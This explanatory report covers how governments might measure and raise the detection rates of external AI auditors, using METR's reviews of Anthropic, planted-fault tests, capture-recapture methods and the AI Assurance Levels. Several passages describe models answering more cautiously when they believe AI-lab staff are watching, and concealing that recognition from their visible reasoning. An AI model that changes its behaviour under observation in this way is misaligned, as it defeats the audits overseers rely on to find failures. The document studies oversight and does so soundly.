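# How far governments can set the detection rates that external AI auditors achieve

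## What a detection rate is and what it is made of

An external AI auditor is a person or organisation outside an AI developer that examines the developer's systems or practices and reports on them. These auditors look for failures, meaning dangerous behaviours, broken safeguards, false safety claims or breaches of rules. The detection rate is the share of existing failures that an audit finds and reports. Governments can try to raise it by writing audit standards, giving auditors rights of access, funding the work, deciding who hires and pays the auditor, and inspecting the auditors themselves. How much these measures help depends on why auditors miss failures.

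### Who audits AI systems, and for what

Non-profits do much of the outside work on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. METR, based in Berkeley, has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also test some models before release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) credits them with finding safety issues that developers then fixed. Commercial firms are entering the field too. Accenture evaluates for Anthropic, and the cybersecurity assessor Schellman sells accredited AI assurance. Schellman's chief executive, Desai (2026), asks in *Schellman CEO* who audits the AI auditors, a question in which her firm has a commercial stake.

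Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover deliberate misuse (cyberattacks, for instance), unintended behaviour by the system, information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI. In each area, the auditor would verify the company's claims and evaluate its systems and practices against its own policies, the law and good industry practice.

An audit from autumn 2026 illustrates the work. METR examined the section on AI automating research and development in a report that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had published in August on the risks its models pose. A small team spent 11 weeks on the wider assessment. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team reviewed internal performance data, computing and staffing figures and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees, but did not have unrestricted access to internal systems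 or unreleased models.

METR's evaluators also read a private version of Anthropic's risk report, which differed from the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

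It is debatable whether the public wording was a failure, since 1.97 is less than two. An earlier case is clearer. METR (2026) reviewed the same section of Anthropic's February report and found that the company had counted one missing survey answer as a "no". METR judged the evidence inadequate for the conclusion but still agreed with the conclusion. An auditor can report a real failure in a safety case even if the system is not dangerous.

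### Detection rate, finding rate, deficiency rate

The finding rate is the number of failures that auditors report per audit. It is easy to count but unreliable as a measure of how good the auditors are, because it depends on how many failures exist as well as on the share that the auditors catch. It can therefore move in the opposite direction from the detection rate.

Suppose auditors carry out ten audits in a year, on systems that contain 20 failures between them, and report 10. The finding rate is 1 per audit and the detection rate is 50%. The next year they carry out ten audits on more complicated systems, which contain 60 failures, and report 18. The finding rate has risen to 1.8 per audit, but the detection rate has fallen to 30%. A minister who saw only the number of findings would conclude that the audits were improving. If developers then clean up their systems so that only 5 failures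 remain, and the auditors report 4 of them, the finding rate drops to 0.4 while the detection rate rises to 80%.

A detection rate is also meaningful only alongside the number of false alarms, or reported failures that do not exist, because an auditor who flags everything would have a perfect detection rate but be useless.

A deficiency rate is the share of inspected audits in which an inspector judges the auditor's own work inadequate. In US financial auditing this rate has been 46%, which the head of the audit regulator called "unacceptably high". Yet *The State of Audit Quality* (Doxey, Mathews and colleagues, 2025) finds that auditors' opinions are very accurate. Both can be true because an auditor may skip a required step on accounts that contain no serious error, so a 46% deficiency rate does not mean that auditors miss 46% of misstatements.

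When failures are rare, accuracy mostly reflects their rarity, so high accuracy doesn't show that auditors are good at detecting them. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 companies have seriously misstated accounts, and an auditor approves all 1,000 without looking. That auditor is right 98% of the time but has a detection rate of zero.

The denominator is hard to know in AI as well. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) highlights Anthropic's disclosure that a gap in one of its classifiers, the automated filters that screen for dangerous content, went unnoticed for eleven months. The gap belonged in the denominator of any audit of those safeguards during that period, but nobody could have counted it at the time.

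### DeAngelo's definition and the audit risk model

The usual starting point in research on financial auditing is DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*. She defined audit quality as the joint probability that an auditor discovers a breach in the client's accounting system and reports it. (Strictly, she meant the probability as the market assesses it, so her definition concerns what people believe about an auditor. The detection rate concerns what the auditor really does.) Written out, it is a product:

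audit quality = P(discover) × P(report, given discovery)

An auditor who discovers 80% of breaches and reports half of those has a detection rate of 40%, the same as one who discovers 40% and reports them all. To improve, the first auditor needs a reason to report more of what they find, while the second needs better methods or more access.

*Measuring Audit Quality*, by Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, lists DeAngelo's definition as one of the two most cited. The other, from DeFond and Zhang in 2014, equates higher audit quality with "greater assurance of high financial reporting quality". This definition is broader and arguably closer to what investors care about, but it gives no obvious way to distinguish a good auditor from a client with good accounts. DeAngelo's suits this question better because it starts from an existing breach.

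Practising auditors use a related formula, the audit risk model. Teaching notes such as aCOWtancy's *ACCA AA Syllabus B. Planning And Risk Assessment* give it as

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

The official US definitions of audit risk and its components are in *AS 1101*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets standards for the auditors of US listed companies and inspects their work. Audit risk is the risk that the auditor gives an inappropriate opinion on accounts that contain a material misstatement, roughly an error or fraud big enough to matter. Inherent risk is how prone an item is to such a misstatement before anyone considers the company's controls. Control risk is the risk that those controls will neither prevent the misstatement nor catch it in time. Detection risk is the risk that the auditor's procedures miss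 a misstatement that exists.

If, for illustration, inherent risk is 0.5 and control risk is 0.4, a misstatement has a 0.2 chance of reaching the auditor. To hold audit risk at 0.05, the auditor needs a detection risk of 0.25, which means catching three misstatements in four. If the company's controls deteriorate and control risk doubles to 0.8, the auditor has to catch seven in eight to keep audit risk the same. This is why the PCAOB requires a lower detection risk when the risk of misstatement is higher. The auditor lowers detection risk by changing the nature, timing and extent of the tests.

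Inherent risk and control risk are properties of the company being audited. A government that makes AI developers test their own models more thoroughly lowers audit risk without making external auditors better at finding failures. That may well be the better policy, but it changes how many failures exist, while the detection rate is the share of the remaining failures that auditors catch.

The model also has no separate term for an auditor who finds the misstatement but doesn't report it. DeAngelo's definition does, but it groups everything that comes before the report under the single word "discover".

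### Four factors

For AI audits that word hides too much, because rules on scope, access and expertise each affect a different part of discovery. Splitting it in three gives

detection rate = coverage × exposure × recognition × reporting

This four-way split is a working device made for the question of what governments can change. It is not an established formula.

Coverage is the probability that an existing failure lies within what the audit examines. Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Laws can also define the scope of audits badly. The Center for Democracy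 and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* gives the example of a 2021 New York City law on audits of AI hiring tools, whose scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much.

Exposure is the probability that a covered failure is visible to the auditor in a test, a record or an interview. No test of the model, however long, would have shown METR the gap between Anthropic's public and private wording. Models can also lower exposure. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an experiment in which the non-profit lab Transluce kept the tasks the same and varied who the model believed it was talking to. Models tended to answer more cautiously when they believed they were talking to employees of AI labs. The effects were small on average, but newer models no longer reveal in their visible reasoning that they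 have recognised the person, which makes the behaviour harder to spot.

Recognition is the probability that the auditor identifies an exposed failure as a failure. The miscounted survey answer was visible to anyone who read the underlying data, but someone still had to notice it. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who told Krywko that he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks an audit team needs expertise matching every role on the development team. He also says that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors mainly need access to people.

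Reporting is the probability that a recognised failure appears in the report given to those entitled to it. Terms vary widely, even for one evaluator and one company. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an agreement that let Anthropic veto publication, though Anthropic redacted nothing and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. METR's later, deeper *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Whether such redactions lower the reporting factor depends on who is entitled to the full version. If a regulator received it, redacting the public summary would not lower the factor, but under a voluntary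 arrangement there may be nobody entitled to the full version.

Each factor is conditional on the one before it, so recognition counts only failures that the audit covered and exposed. Multiplying the factors therefore gives the exact detection rate, even if they are not independent. The conditioning also means that a change in one factor can change a later one. If better access exposes subtler failures, the average exposed failure becomes harder to recognise, and the recognition factor may fall even though the auditors are as skilled as before.

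### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Let coverage be 0.8, exposure 0.7, recognition 0.6 and reporting 0.9. None of these looks terrible, yet

0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.30

Out of 100 failures, 80 fall within the audit's scope, 56 of those become visible during the audit, the auditors recognise about 34, and about 30 reach the report, so the detection rate is about 0.30. Raising exposure, the share of in-scope failures that become visible, from 0.7 to 0.9 lifts the detection rate to 0.39. Making reporting perfect lifts it only to 0.34, because the auditors already report about 90% of the failures they recognise.

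| Factor | Invented value | Detection rate if this factor alone became perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.8 | 0.38 |
| Exposure | 0.7 | 0.43 |
| Recognition | 0.6 | 0.50 |
| Reporting | 0.9 | 0.34 |

Raising a factor to 1 divides the detection rate by that factor's old value, so the weakest factor always offers the largest possible gain. That gain may not be the easiest to achieve, though. Improving recognition might take years of training and research, while a change in the law could widen coverage within months. Improving any single factor also has a limited effect, since even with all four factors at 0.9, auditors would still miss about a third of failures.

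A lever can also raise one factor while lowering another. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access, which should raise exposure. Chiodo worries that auditors with a badge, a desk and a place at Friday drinks will find it hard to criticise people who have become almost their friends. If embedding auditors raised exposure from 0.7 to 0.9 and lowered reporting from 0.9 to 0.7, the detection rate would stay at 0.30.

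### What governments can set

Audit standards mainly affect coverage, because they fix what an auditor must examine. To a lesser degree they affect recognition, because they can define what counts as a finding. Access rights mainly affect exposure. Money for staff, training and research into testing methods mostly improves recognition, though better tests also raise exposure. Rules on who chooses and pays the auditor affect reporting, because an auditor who depends on the client for next year's contract has a reason to soften bad news. Inspection of auditors mainly affects recognition and reporting, but less directly. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, with the power to revoke accreditation. The threat of losing accreditation gives auditors a reason to look carefully and to report what they see.

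A government can order or pay for all of these, but that is different from ordering a result. For example, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have each agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The pledge is voluntary and sets no date by which the auditors must finish. A company could fully keep it by hiring an auditor who finds nothing.

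A minimum is more demanding, because an audit or auditor that falls below it does not qualify. The PCAOB sets its minimum in words, requiring "reasonable assurance" and an audit risk that is "appropriately low". A government could also use a number. For example, it could plant ten faults in a test system, count how many each audit team finds, and refuse accreditation to any team that finds fewer than seven. However, technology limits how high a minimum can go. Brundage and colleagues set out four levels of assurance for AI audits and consider the top two not yet feasible, so audits would fall short of a law that required either of them today.

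The achieved rate is the share of real failures that auditors find and report. A team that catches seven planted faults in ten might catch only four real failures in ten, since real failures include kinds that nobody thought to plant. Governments can influence this rate through inputs and minimum requirements, but they cannot set it by decree. Checking it requires an estimate of how many failures the auditors missed.

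## How detection rates are measured when nobody knows how many failures exist

A government that ordered auditors to find 70% of failures could not tell from their reports whether they had complied, because an audit report lists only the failures the auditors found.

The crudest way to estimate how many failures inspectors missed is to scale up the number they found. Inspectors from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) examine about 5% of the activities at nuclear plants, and in one year they recorded 846 "green" findings, the least serious grade. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, calculated that they might have found another 16,074 if they had examined everything (846 divided by 0.05, minus the 846 already found). This corrects only for the activities inspectors didn't examine. The estimate is too high if inspectors focus on activities where they expect trouble,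 and it should be about twice as large if they miss half the violations in the activities they examine.

Five other methods try to account for failures that auditors could have seen and didn't.

### Backchecks

A backcheck is an independent repeat of an auditor's measurement. A second team has to examine a random sample of the audited sites or systems soon after the auditor does, as researchers arranged for pollution audits of factories in Gujarat, India. If the second team finds 50 failures and the auditors had reported 20 of them, the estimated detection rate is 40%.

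A detection rate measured this way depends on how good the second team is. Failures that both teams miss are left out of the calculation, and a factory can change its emissions between the two visits. The second team also has to examine the audited system itself. PCAOB inspectors mostly review the auditor's work, so their inspections produce a deficiency rate rather than a detection rate.

The comparison also has to be independent. The Los Angeles Times article *Study Faults NRC on Problems at Nuclear Plants* describes an anti-nuclear group's comparison of the NRC's public reports with confidential reports by an industry body that also inspects reactors. The NRC's reports included fewer than half of the shortcomings on the industry body's lists. But NRC inspectors had access to those lists, so the gap can't be used to measure how well they find problems unaided. They may have under-reported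 or disagreed about which problems were worth recording.

### Planted faults

An organiser who plants faults knows how many were planted and can calculate what share of them auditors find. AI researchers have begun to do this with AuditBench, a collection of language models that they trained to have hidden behaviours.

Tests with few faults give imprecise detection rates. If an auditor finds 7 of 10 faults, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 93%. Narrowing it to roughly ten percentage points either side requires a test with about 80 faults. The organiser also has to include some systems without faults to measure false alarms.

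Planted faults can also help estimate how many real failures a system contains. Suppose the team that found 7 of the 10 planted faults also found 14 real ones. If real and planted faults are equally hard to find, those 14 are 70% of the total, so the system contains 20 real failures. If the team catches only 40% of real failures, the total is 35, but the test results would be the same.

### Overlap between independent auditors

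Suppose two auditors examine the same system without comparing notes. Auditor A finds 20 failures, auditor B finds 15, and 6 failures are on both lists. A found 6 of B's 15, or 40%. If B's list is a fair sample of all the failures, A finds 40% of all failures, and A's 20 findings imply a total of 50. Similarly, B found 6 of A's 20, or 30%, so if A's list is a fair sample, B's 15 findings also imply a total of 50.

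estimated total = A's findings × B's findings / common findings = 20 × 15 / 6 = 50

Between them the auditors found 29 different failures (20 + 15 − 6), so by this estimate 21 escaped them both.

Ecologists use the same arithmetic to count animals. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and see what share of the next catch is marked. Krebs (2011), in *A brief history of the many faces of detection in ecology*, recalls that the early methods of Lincoln and Petersen treated detection as fairly simple to estimate, while ecologists who knew their animals worried about "unequal catchability". Some animals are easy to trap and turn up in both catches, while others avoid every trap.

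Failures also differ in how easy they are to find. Suppose a system has 100 failures, half of them easy to find and half hard. Each auditor catches 80% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, so each finds 45. They share about 32 or 33 findings, almost all of them easy. The formula then gives a total of about 62 failures and a detection rate of 72% for each auditor, when the true rate is 45%.

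Failures that neither auditor can detect distort the estimates even more. If the system that A and B examined contained another 50 such failures, their lists would be the same and the formula would still give detection rates of 40% and 30%, but the true rates would be 20% and 15%.

Other errors make the estimated total too high. If A specialises in security and B in the model's behaviour, their lists will barely overlap, which inflates the estimate. False alarms have a similar effect, because two auditors seldom report the same nonexistent failure.

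The estimate is also unstable when the overlap is small. With 3 common findings instead of 6, the estimated total doubles to 100, and with none the formula gives no estimate. Software engineers had this problem when they applied overlap methods to the findings of people inspecting the same software for defects. *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models* proposes a rule for choosing between the best overlap model and an alternative method. The rule was no more accurate than the overlap model, but it avoided extreme outliers.

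### Statistical models of violation and detection

Regulators rarely send two teams everywhere, but they often have years of records in which different inspectors visited similar sites. Feinstein (1989), in *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, used more than 1,000 NRC inspections to estimate violations and detection together. He modelled violations as a Poisson process, meaning events that occur independently at some average rate, and then allowed for inspectors who miss some of them. In its simplest form, this gives

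expected recorded violations = violations at the plant × inspector's detection rate

He also allowed for violations that persist, so that a later inspector might find what an earlier one had missed.

One inspection can't separate the two terms on the right. If an inspector records two violations, the plant may have had only those two, or it may have had ten, of which the inspector caught a fifth. Comparing inspectors shows their relative detection rates. If one inspector records an average of 3 violations at a group of plants and another records 1.5 at equally compliant plants, the second inspector's detection rate is half the first's. Determining whether the rates are 80% and 40% or 40% and 20% requires further assumptions.

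Economists call this approach detection controlled estimation, the title of a 1990 paper by Feinstein. *Exploring the Information Asymmetry Gap*, a draft by Macher, Mayo and Nickerson, reports that Feinstein found significant variation among individual inspectors at both the NRC and the US workplace safety agency. The draft itself studies 14 years of drug-plant inspections by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Other things being equal, some investigators were 30% more likely than the median to impose a sanction, and others 20% less likely. These are differences in sanction rates, not detection rates, because a lenient investigator may see a violation and let it pass.

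For tax audits, Feinstein (1991), in *An Econometric Analysis of Income Tax Evasion and Its Detection*, went further and estimated the level of detection. He used detailed audits by the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which also funded the work. One equation predicts how much income a taxpayer conceals from characteristics such as income and occupation. The other predicts what share of it the examiner detects, from the examiner's grade, the complexity of the return and, for examiners with at least 15 cases, who the examiner is. Both equations include a random term. An audit that finds nothing can then come about in two ways:

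P(nothing found) = P(no evasion) + P(evasion) × P(none of it detected)

Feinstein chose the values that best fitted the pattern of clean returns and detected evasion. He estimated that the average examiner detected about 50% of evasion in both 1982 and 1985. Differences between examiners explained at least as much of the variation in detected evasion as differences between taxpayers did. For 1985, he estimated total evasion at 1.96 times the detected amount, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.47 to 2.45.

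Feinstein urged caution about the 50% figure because the data don't firmly establish the absolute level. He also assumed that examiners never report evasion that isn't there. *A Bayesian Partial Identification Approach to Inferring the Prevalence of Accounting Misconduct* (Hahn, 2014) treats this kind of problem as one of partial identification, in which the data narrow the answer to a range rather than a single value. For example, if regulators catch 2% of all companies misstating their accounts, and the detection rate could be anywhere from 20% to 80%, then between 2.5% and 10% of all companies are misstating them.

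Comparisons between inspectors have a weakness too, because managers don't assign inspectors at random. *Regulation, Compliance, and Proximity*, by Amore, Le Coq and Schwenen, finds that less experienced nuclear inspectors disproportionately go to plants far from the regional office. If those plants also have more or fewer violations, a simple comparison will mix the effect of the plant with the effect of the inspector. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that the number of NRC findings differed between regions and asked the agency to work out why. Differences between the plants, the inspectors or both could explain the gap.

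### Failures that come to light later

Some missed failures eventually become obvious. In spring 2000, during a refuelling outage at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, rusty streams were visible on the lid of the reactor vessel. The owner mistook this evidence of a coolant leak for water leaking from above and restarted the reactor. *Nuclear Inspections*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, recounts that in 2002 workers found that the coolant had eaten a hole the size of a football in the lid. *The NRC and Nuclear Power Safety in 2012*, by the same group, proposes that the NRC check after every near-miss whether routine inspections should have found the violations sooner.

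To calculate a detection rate, researchers collect failures that are now known to have existed and check what auditors reported at the time. Rice and Weber (2012), in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, did this for US companies that had corrected misstated accounts. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires companies to report whether their internal financial controls work, and many of these reports also need an audit. Every company in the sample had a control weakness while its accounts were wrong, so the researchers knew how many companies had a weakness to detect.

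Only 32.4% of the companies had reported a control weakness at the time. The rest, and their auditors, had said the controls were effective. The proportion fell over time, which led Rice and Weber to warn that a recent decline in reported weaknesses might not mean controls had improved. Companies were less likely to report weaknesses if they were larger or paid their auditors more for non-audit work, and more likely to if audit effort was greater. A follow-up by Rice, Weber and Wu covered 659 companies that corrected their accounts between late 2004 and 2010. According to Global Compliance News, 134 of them, or about 20%, had reported weaknesses beforehand.

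The 32.4% may understate how often auditors catch weaknesses in general. A company that reports a weakness early can fix it before it produces a misstatement, so that weakness never enters the sample. Rice and Weber say it is unclear whether their results apply to weaknesses that don't lead to corrected accounts. The figure also doesn't separate weaknesses that nobody noticed from those that someone noticed but didn't report.

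Later failures can also show which audits were weaker, though they do not give a detection rate. Citeline's *BFFs With FDA?* describes research which found that a medical device maker's recall risk rose by 21% when the same FDA investigator inspected it a second time, and by 57% after a third inspection. This is consistent with investigators missing more at companies they know. But recalls include only failures serious enough to surface, and the total number of failures at each company is unknown.

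### What the collapse of Arthur Andersen revealed

Some failures never surface, however long researchers wait. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses an event that exposed many that might otherwise have stayed hidden. Arthur Andersen audited about a fifth of large US listed companies, including the energy company Enron, whose accounting scandal broke in late 2001 and led to Andersen's collapse. Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors, who had good reason to be suspicious. Journalists and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) also searched those clients for similar fraud.

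Dyck and colleagues compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies. They counted misconduct that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. If the two groups were equally dishonest beforehand, and if the extra scrutiny exposed everything at the former Andersen clients, then

share detected in normal times = rate revealed at other companies / rate revealed at former Andersen clients

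The published totals imply about 51 corrections of accounts that went beyond clerical errors among the former Andersen clients, or 14.4%, and about 117 among the others, or 4.9%. Dividing 4.9 by 14.4 gives 0.34, so about a third of these misstatements came to light under normal scrutiny.

| Type of misconduct | Cases revealed | Estimated share detected in normal times |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged fraud that auditors exposed | 21 | 29% |
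| Corrected accounts, excluding clerical errors | 168 | 34% |
| Shareholder lawsuits for securities fraud | 63 | 47% |
| Enforcement releases by the US securities regulator | 59 | 52% |

Their best estimate is 33% (95% confidence interval 24% to 45%). It pools the top two rows, because heavier scrutiny by auditors is most likely to expose those kinds of misconduct. From this they estimate that about 10% of large US listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year. "Fraud" here means alleged fraud, since the cases settled before a verdict.

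There is fairly good evidence that Andersen's clients were about as dishonest as other companies. On eight measures covering 1998 to 2000, they never looked significantly more fraudulent. Dyck and colleagues repeated the comparison for 2004 to 2006, when the special scrutiny should have faded. The ratio was 0.98 for enforcement releases and 1.12 for corrected accounts. It was 0.63 for lawsuits, which is less reassuring, though not statistically different from 1.

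The other assumption, that the scrutiny exposed all the misconduct at former Andersen clients, is almost certainly false, as Dyck and colleagues acknowledge. If the scrutiny exposed only 80% of it, the detection rate falls from 33% to about 26%, so they treat their figure as an upper limit. But if the new auditors were also stricter about borderline accounting, and demanded corrections that other auditors would have considered unnecessary, the true detection rate would be higher than the estimate.

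Most of these figures describe detection by anyone, including journalists, regulators and short sellers. The 29% figure for fraud that auditors exposed is the closest to a detection rate for audits, but it is based on only 21 cases.

### What would work for AI audits now

Governments could start using planted faults now by giving every audit team the same mix of altered and clean models. They could also plant faults in paperwork, like the miscounted survey answer that METR found in Anthropic's February report.

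Backchecks are also feasible, and in one respect they suit AI better than factories. A developer can keep an exact copy of the model the auditors tested, so a second team can examine the same model months later. Interviews are harder to repeat because employees remember what they said the first time.

To make an overlap estimate, a regulator would have to hire two teams, give them the same scope and access, and keep each from seeing the other's findings until both had reported. Shared blind spots would be a serious problem, because teams that use the same AI model to search for failures would tend to miss the same ones. Both teams could also miss the same failure if the audited model behaves well whenever it recognises a test.

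Outside audits of frontier AI companies are still too few, and differ too widely in scope, for statistical models to estimate their detection rates. Feinstein, by comparison, had data from more than 1,000 nuclear inspections.

Failures discovered later can already be used to measure detection rates if developers disclose them and say when they began. Anthropic's eleven-month classifier gap is a candidate. A regulator could list every outside review of the classifiers during that period, check which ones had the gap in scope, and count how many of those reported it.

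Planting faults remains the most practical way to estimate detection rates, but it leaves out much of what determines the real rate. The organiser gives the auditors a system that contains the fault, so coverage is guaranteed. The auditors have no client to offend, so they have little reason to withhold findings. With the invented values used earlier, a team whose real detection rate is 30% would score 42% on planted faults (exposure of 0.7 times recognition of 0.6), even if these were as hard to find as real ones.

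Auditors' detection rates on planted faults probably differ from their rates on real failures, partly because nobody can plant a fault that nobody has imagined. Training a model to have one particular bad behaviour may also leave traces that would be absent if the behaviour had arisen by accident in ordinary training. And auditors who know they are being tested search harder than auditors who expect to find nothing. These differences would make the measured rate too high, but it could also be too low, since an organiser can train a model to conceal its fault more thoroughly than an accidental failure would be concealed. Recreating failures that really happened, such as the classifier gap, would make the test more realistic, but only for kinds of failure that someone has already found.

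## Audit standards: what must be examined and what counts as a finding

Planted-fault tests start with auditors already examining the relevant systems, but in a real audit the company usually chooses which systems they examine unless a rule specifies them. An audit standard is a set of written rules on what auditors must examine, what evidence they need and what they must report.

Standards affect coverage by defining which systems and risks auditors must examine. If auditors must examine models that a developer uses only internally, they can find failures that no test of the public product would reveal. Coverage also depends on when audits happen. An audit every January would never cover a fault that appeared in March and disappeared in October. Brundage and colleagues warn that developers change their systems so often that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks.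 They suggest yearly or half-yearly reviews of slow-changing areas such as governance, extra reviews after new releases or serious incidents, and automated monitoring of behaviour that changes quickly.

Required procedures mostly affect whether auditors recognize a problem. An auditor who has to recount a sample of survey answers is more likely to notice an error like the one METR found in Anthropic's February report than an auditor who only has to read the totals.

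What auditors report depends on the threshold above which they must disclose a finding. If the threshold is high, an auditor can see a failure, judge it minor and leave it out. A standard can also set how auditors treat missing evidence. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without good reason, as financial auditors already do.

Moving the threshold also changes what counts as a failure. Suppose auditors report 30 weaknesses a year, and a new definition excludes the 10 mildest. Findings fall by a third, although the auditors see as much as before. Whether the detection rate has fallen depends on whether those 10 still count as failures.

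### The four AI Assurance Levels

The most detailed proposal for frontier AI is a ladder of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which Brundage and colleagues published in January 2026.

At AAL-1, a small team spends a few weeks to a few months on one system. The auditors query several versions of it with the safety filters on and off, run their own tests for dangerous capabilities, and read a limited set of internal documents. They accept most of what the company tells them without checking it.

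An AAL-2 audit takes months and covers the company as well as the system. Auditors rerun a sample of the company's internal tests, read records of release decisions and past incidents, and interview staff in several departments. They also check that the model they tested is the one the company deployed. METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic had some of these features but covered only one area of risk.

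An AAL-3 audit would run for years and cover everything the company does. Auditors would have white-box access, which lets them examine the models' internals, and would watch training runs and major safety decisions as they happened. AAL-4 auditors would assume that the company will cheat if it can. Several independently chosen teams would make unannounced inspections, and engineers would take sample chips apart to look for tampering. Brundage and colleagues envision uses such as checking a safety agreement between the United States and China.

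| Level | What auditors could detect | What could still escape them | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Dangers that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Capabilities that take skill to elicit; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Sloppy practice and cherry-picked test results in the areas examined | Problems in areas they didn't sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
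| AAL-3 | Most concealment, including undisclosed major training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

AAL-3 and AAL-4, the top two levels, are not yet feasible because they depend on immature technology and much more cooperation from companies. To rule out a secret training run, auditors would have to account for the company's computing power, which is technically hard to do well. AAL-3 also needs cryptographic evidence that training records are genuine, while AAL-4 needs logs that nobody can alter unnoticed and hardware that can verify what it has run. In January, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon, but they called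 both dates uncertain. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

The lists of what each level can detect are expert judgements that name kinds of failure but give no detection rates. A government that required AAL-2 would know roughly how much work auditors were doing and which kinds of failure they might find. It would need to plant faults or have a second team audit the same system to learn what share of those failures the auditors found.

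### Standards that check procedures

Companies can already buy certification against a different kind of standard. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines through which a company controls its AI work. The company has to assess risks, choose controls, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, applies to the certifiers and includes requirements for their competence and how they conduct certification audits. Neither standard limits how often a model may behave dangerously.

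A certifier would check whether the company tests models for hacking skills before release, who approves the results, and whether staff followed the procedure. The company can pass even if its tests are too weak to reveal dangerous skills. The company also decides which parts of its business the management system covers, so it has some control over what the certifier examines.

Reviewing a company's procedures can nevertheless expose failures that testing its model would miss. An auditor who asked how Anthropic's staff check the coverage of their content filters might have spotted a weakness in that routine, even without finding the gap that lasted eleven months. In *Code & conduct*, a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Groves (2024) argues that audits should include both technical tests and a review of the organisation's processes. AAL-2 combines the two by having auditors read the release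 checklist and then rerun some of the tests it lists.

### What happened when US regulators loosened a standard

US financial auditing provides evidence on how changing a standard affects detection. When auditors examine a company's internal financial controls, they must give an adverse opinion if they find a material weakness. Until 2007, auditors followed Auditing Standard 2 (AS2), which critics blamed for duplicated work and high fees. The PCAOB's inspectors agreed that audits under AS2 were inefficient, and the board replaced the standard with Auditing Standard 5 (AS5).

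AS5 gave auditors more discretion. For companies with many locations, it refocused testing "on risk rather than coverage" (Federal Register, 2007). Auditors no longer had to evaluate management's process for assessing controls, and they could rely more on earlier audits and other people's work.

The threshold for a finding also changed. AS2 had defined a material weakness as one that left "more than a remote likelihood" of a material misstatement getting through (Hamilton, 2007). AS5 replaced this with "a reasonable possibility". According to Compliance Week, the board said the old wording may have led auditors to apply a stricter test than the board had intended.

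The PCAOB (2007) designed these changes partly to make auditors more likely to find weaknesses before they caused misstatements. DeFond and Lennox (2015), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, found that the four largest audit firms gave adverse opinions to 10.0% of clients in 2005, 6.3% in 2007 and 1.9% in 2010. The rate had already dropped by 2007, the year of the change, so part of the fall may not be due to AS5.

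In 2009 an official at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, offered two explanations for the fall in the share of adverse opinions, which is a kind of finding rate. Companies might have fixed their weaknesses, or auditors might have stopped identifying or reporting them. Either would lower the rate. The new definition offers a third possible explanation, that auditors were seeing the same problems but no longer classifying them as material.

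To separate these explanations, DeFond and Lennox looked, as Rice and Weber had, at companies that later corrected materially misstated accounts and so must have had a material weakness at the time. If companies had simply improved their controls, this group would have been smaller, but auditors should have caught the weaknesses at about the same share of its companies. A change in the wording shouldn't have changed that share much either, because these weaknesses had let real misstatements through.

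| Clients of the four largest firms | 2005 | 2010 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All clients: share with adverse opinions | 10.0% | 1.9% | 3.6% |
| Clients with misstated accounts: share with adverse opinions | 19.9% | 3.8% | 9.0% |

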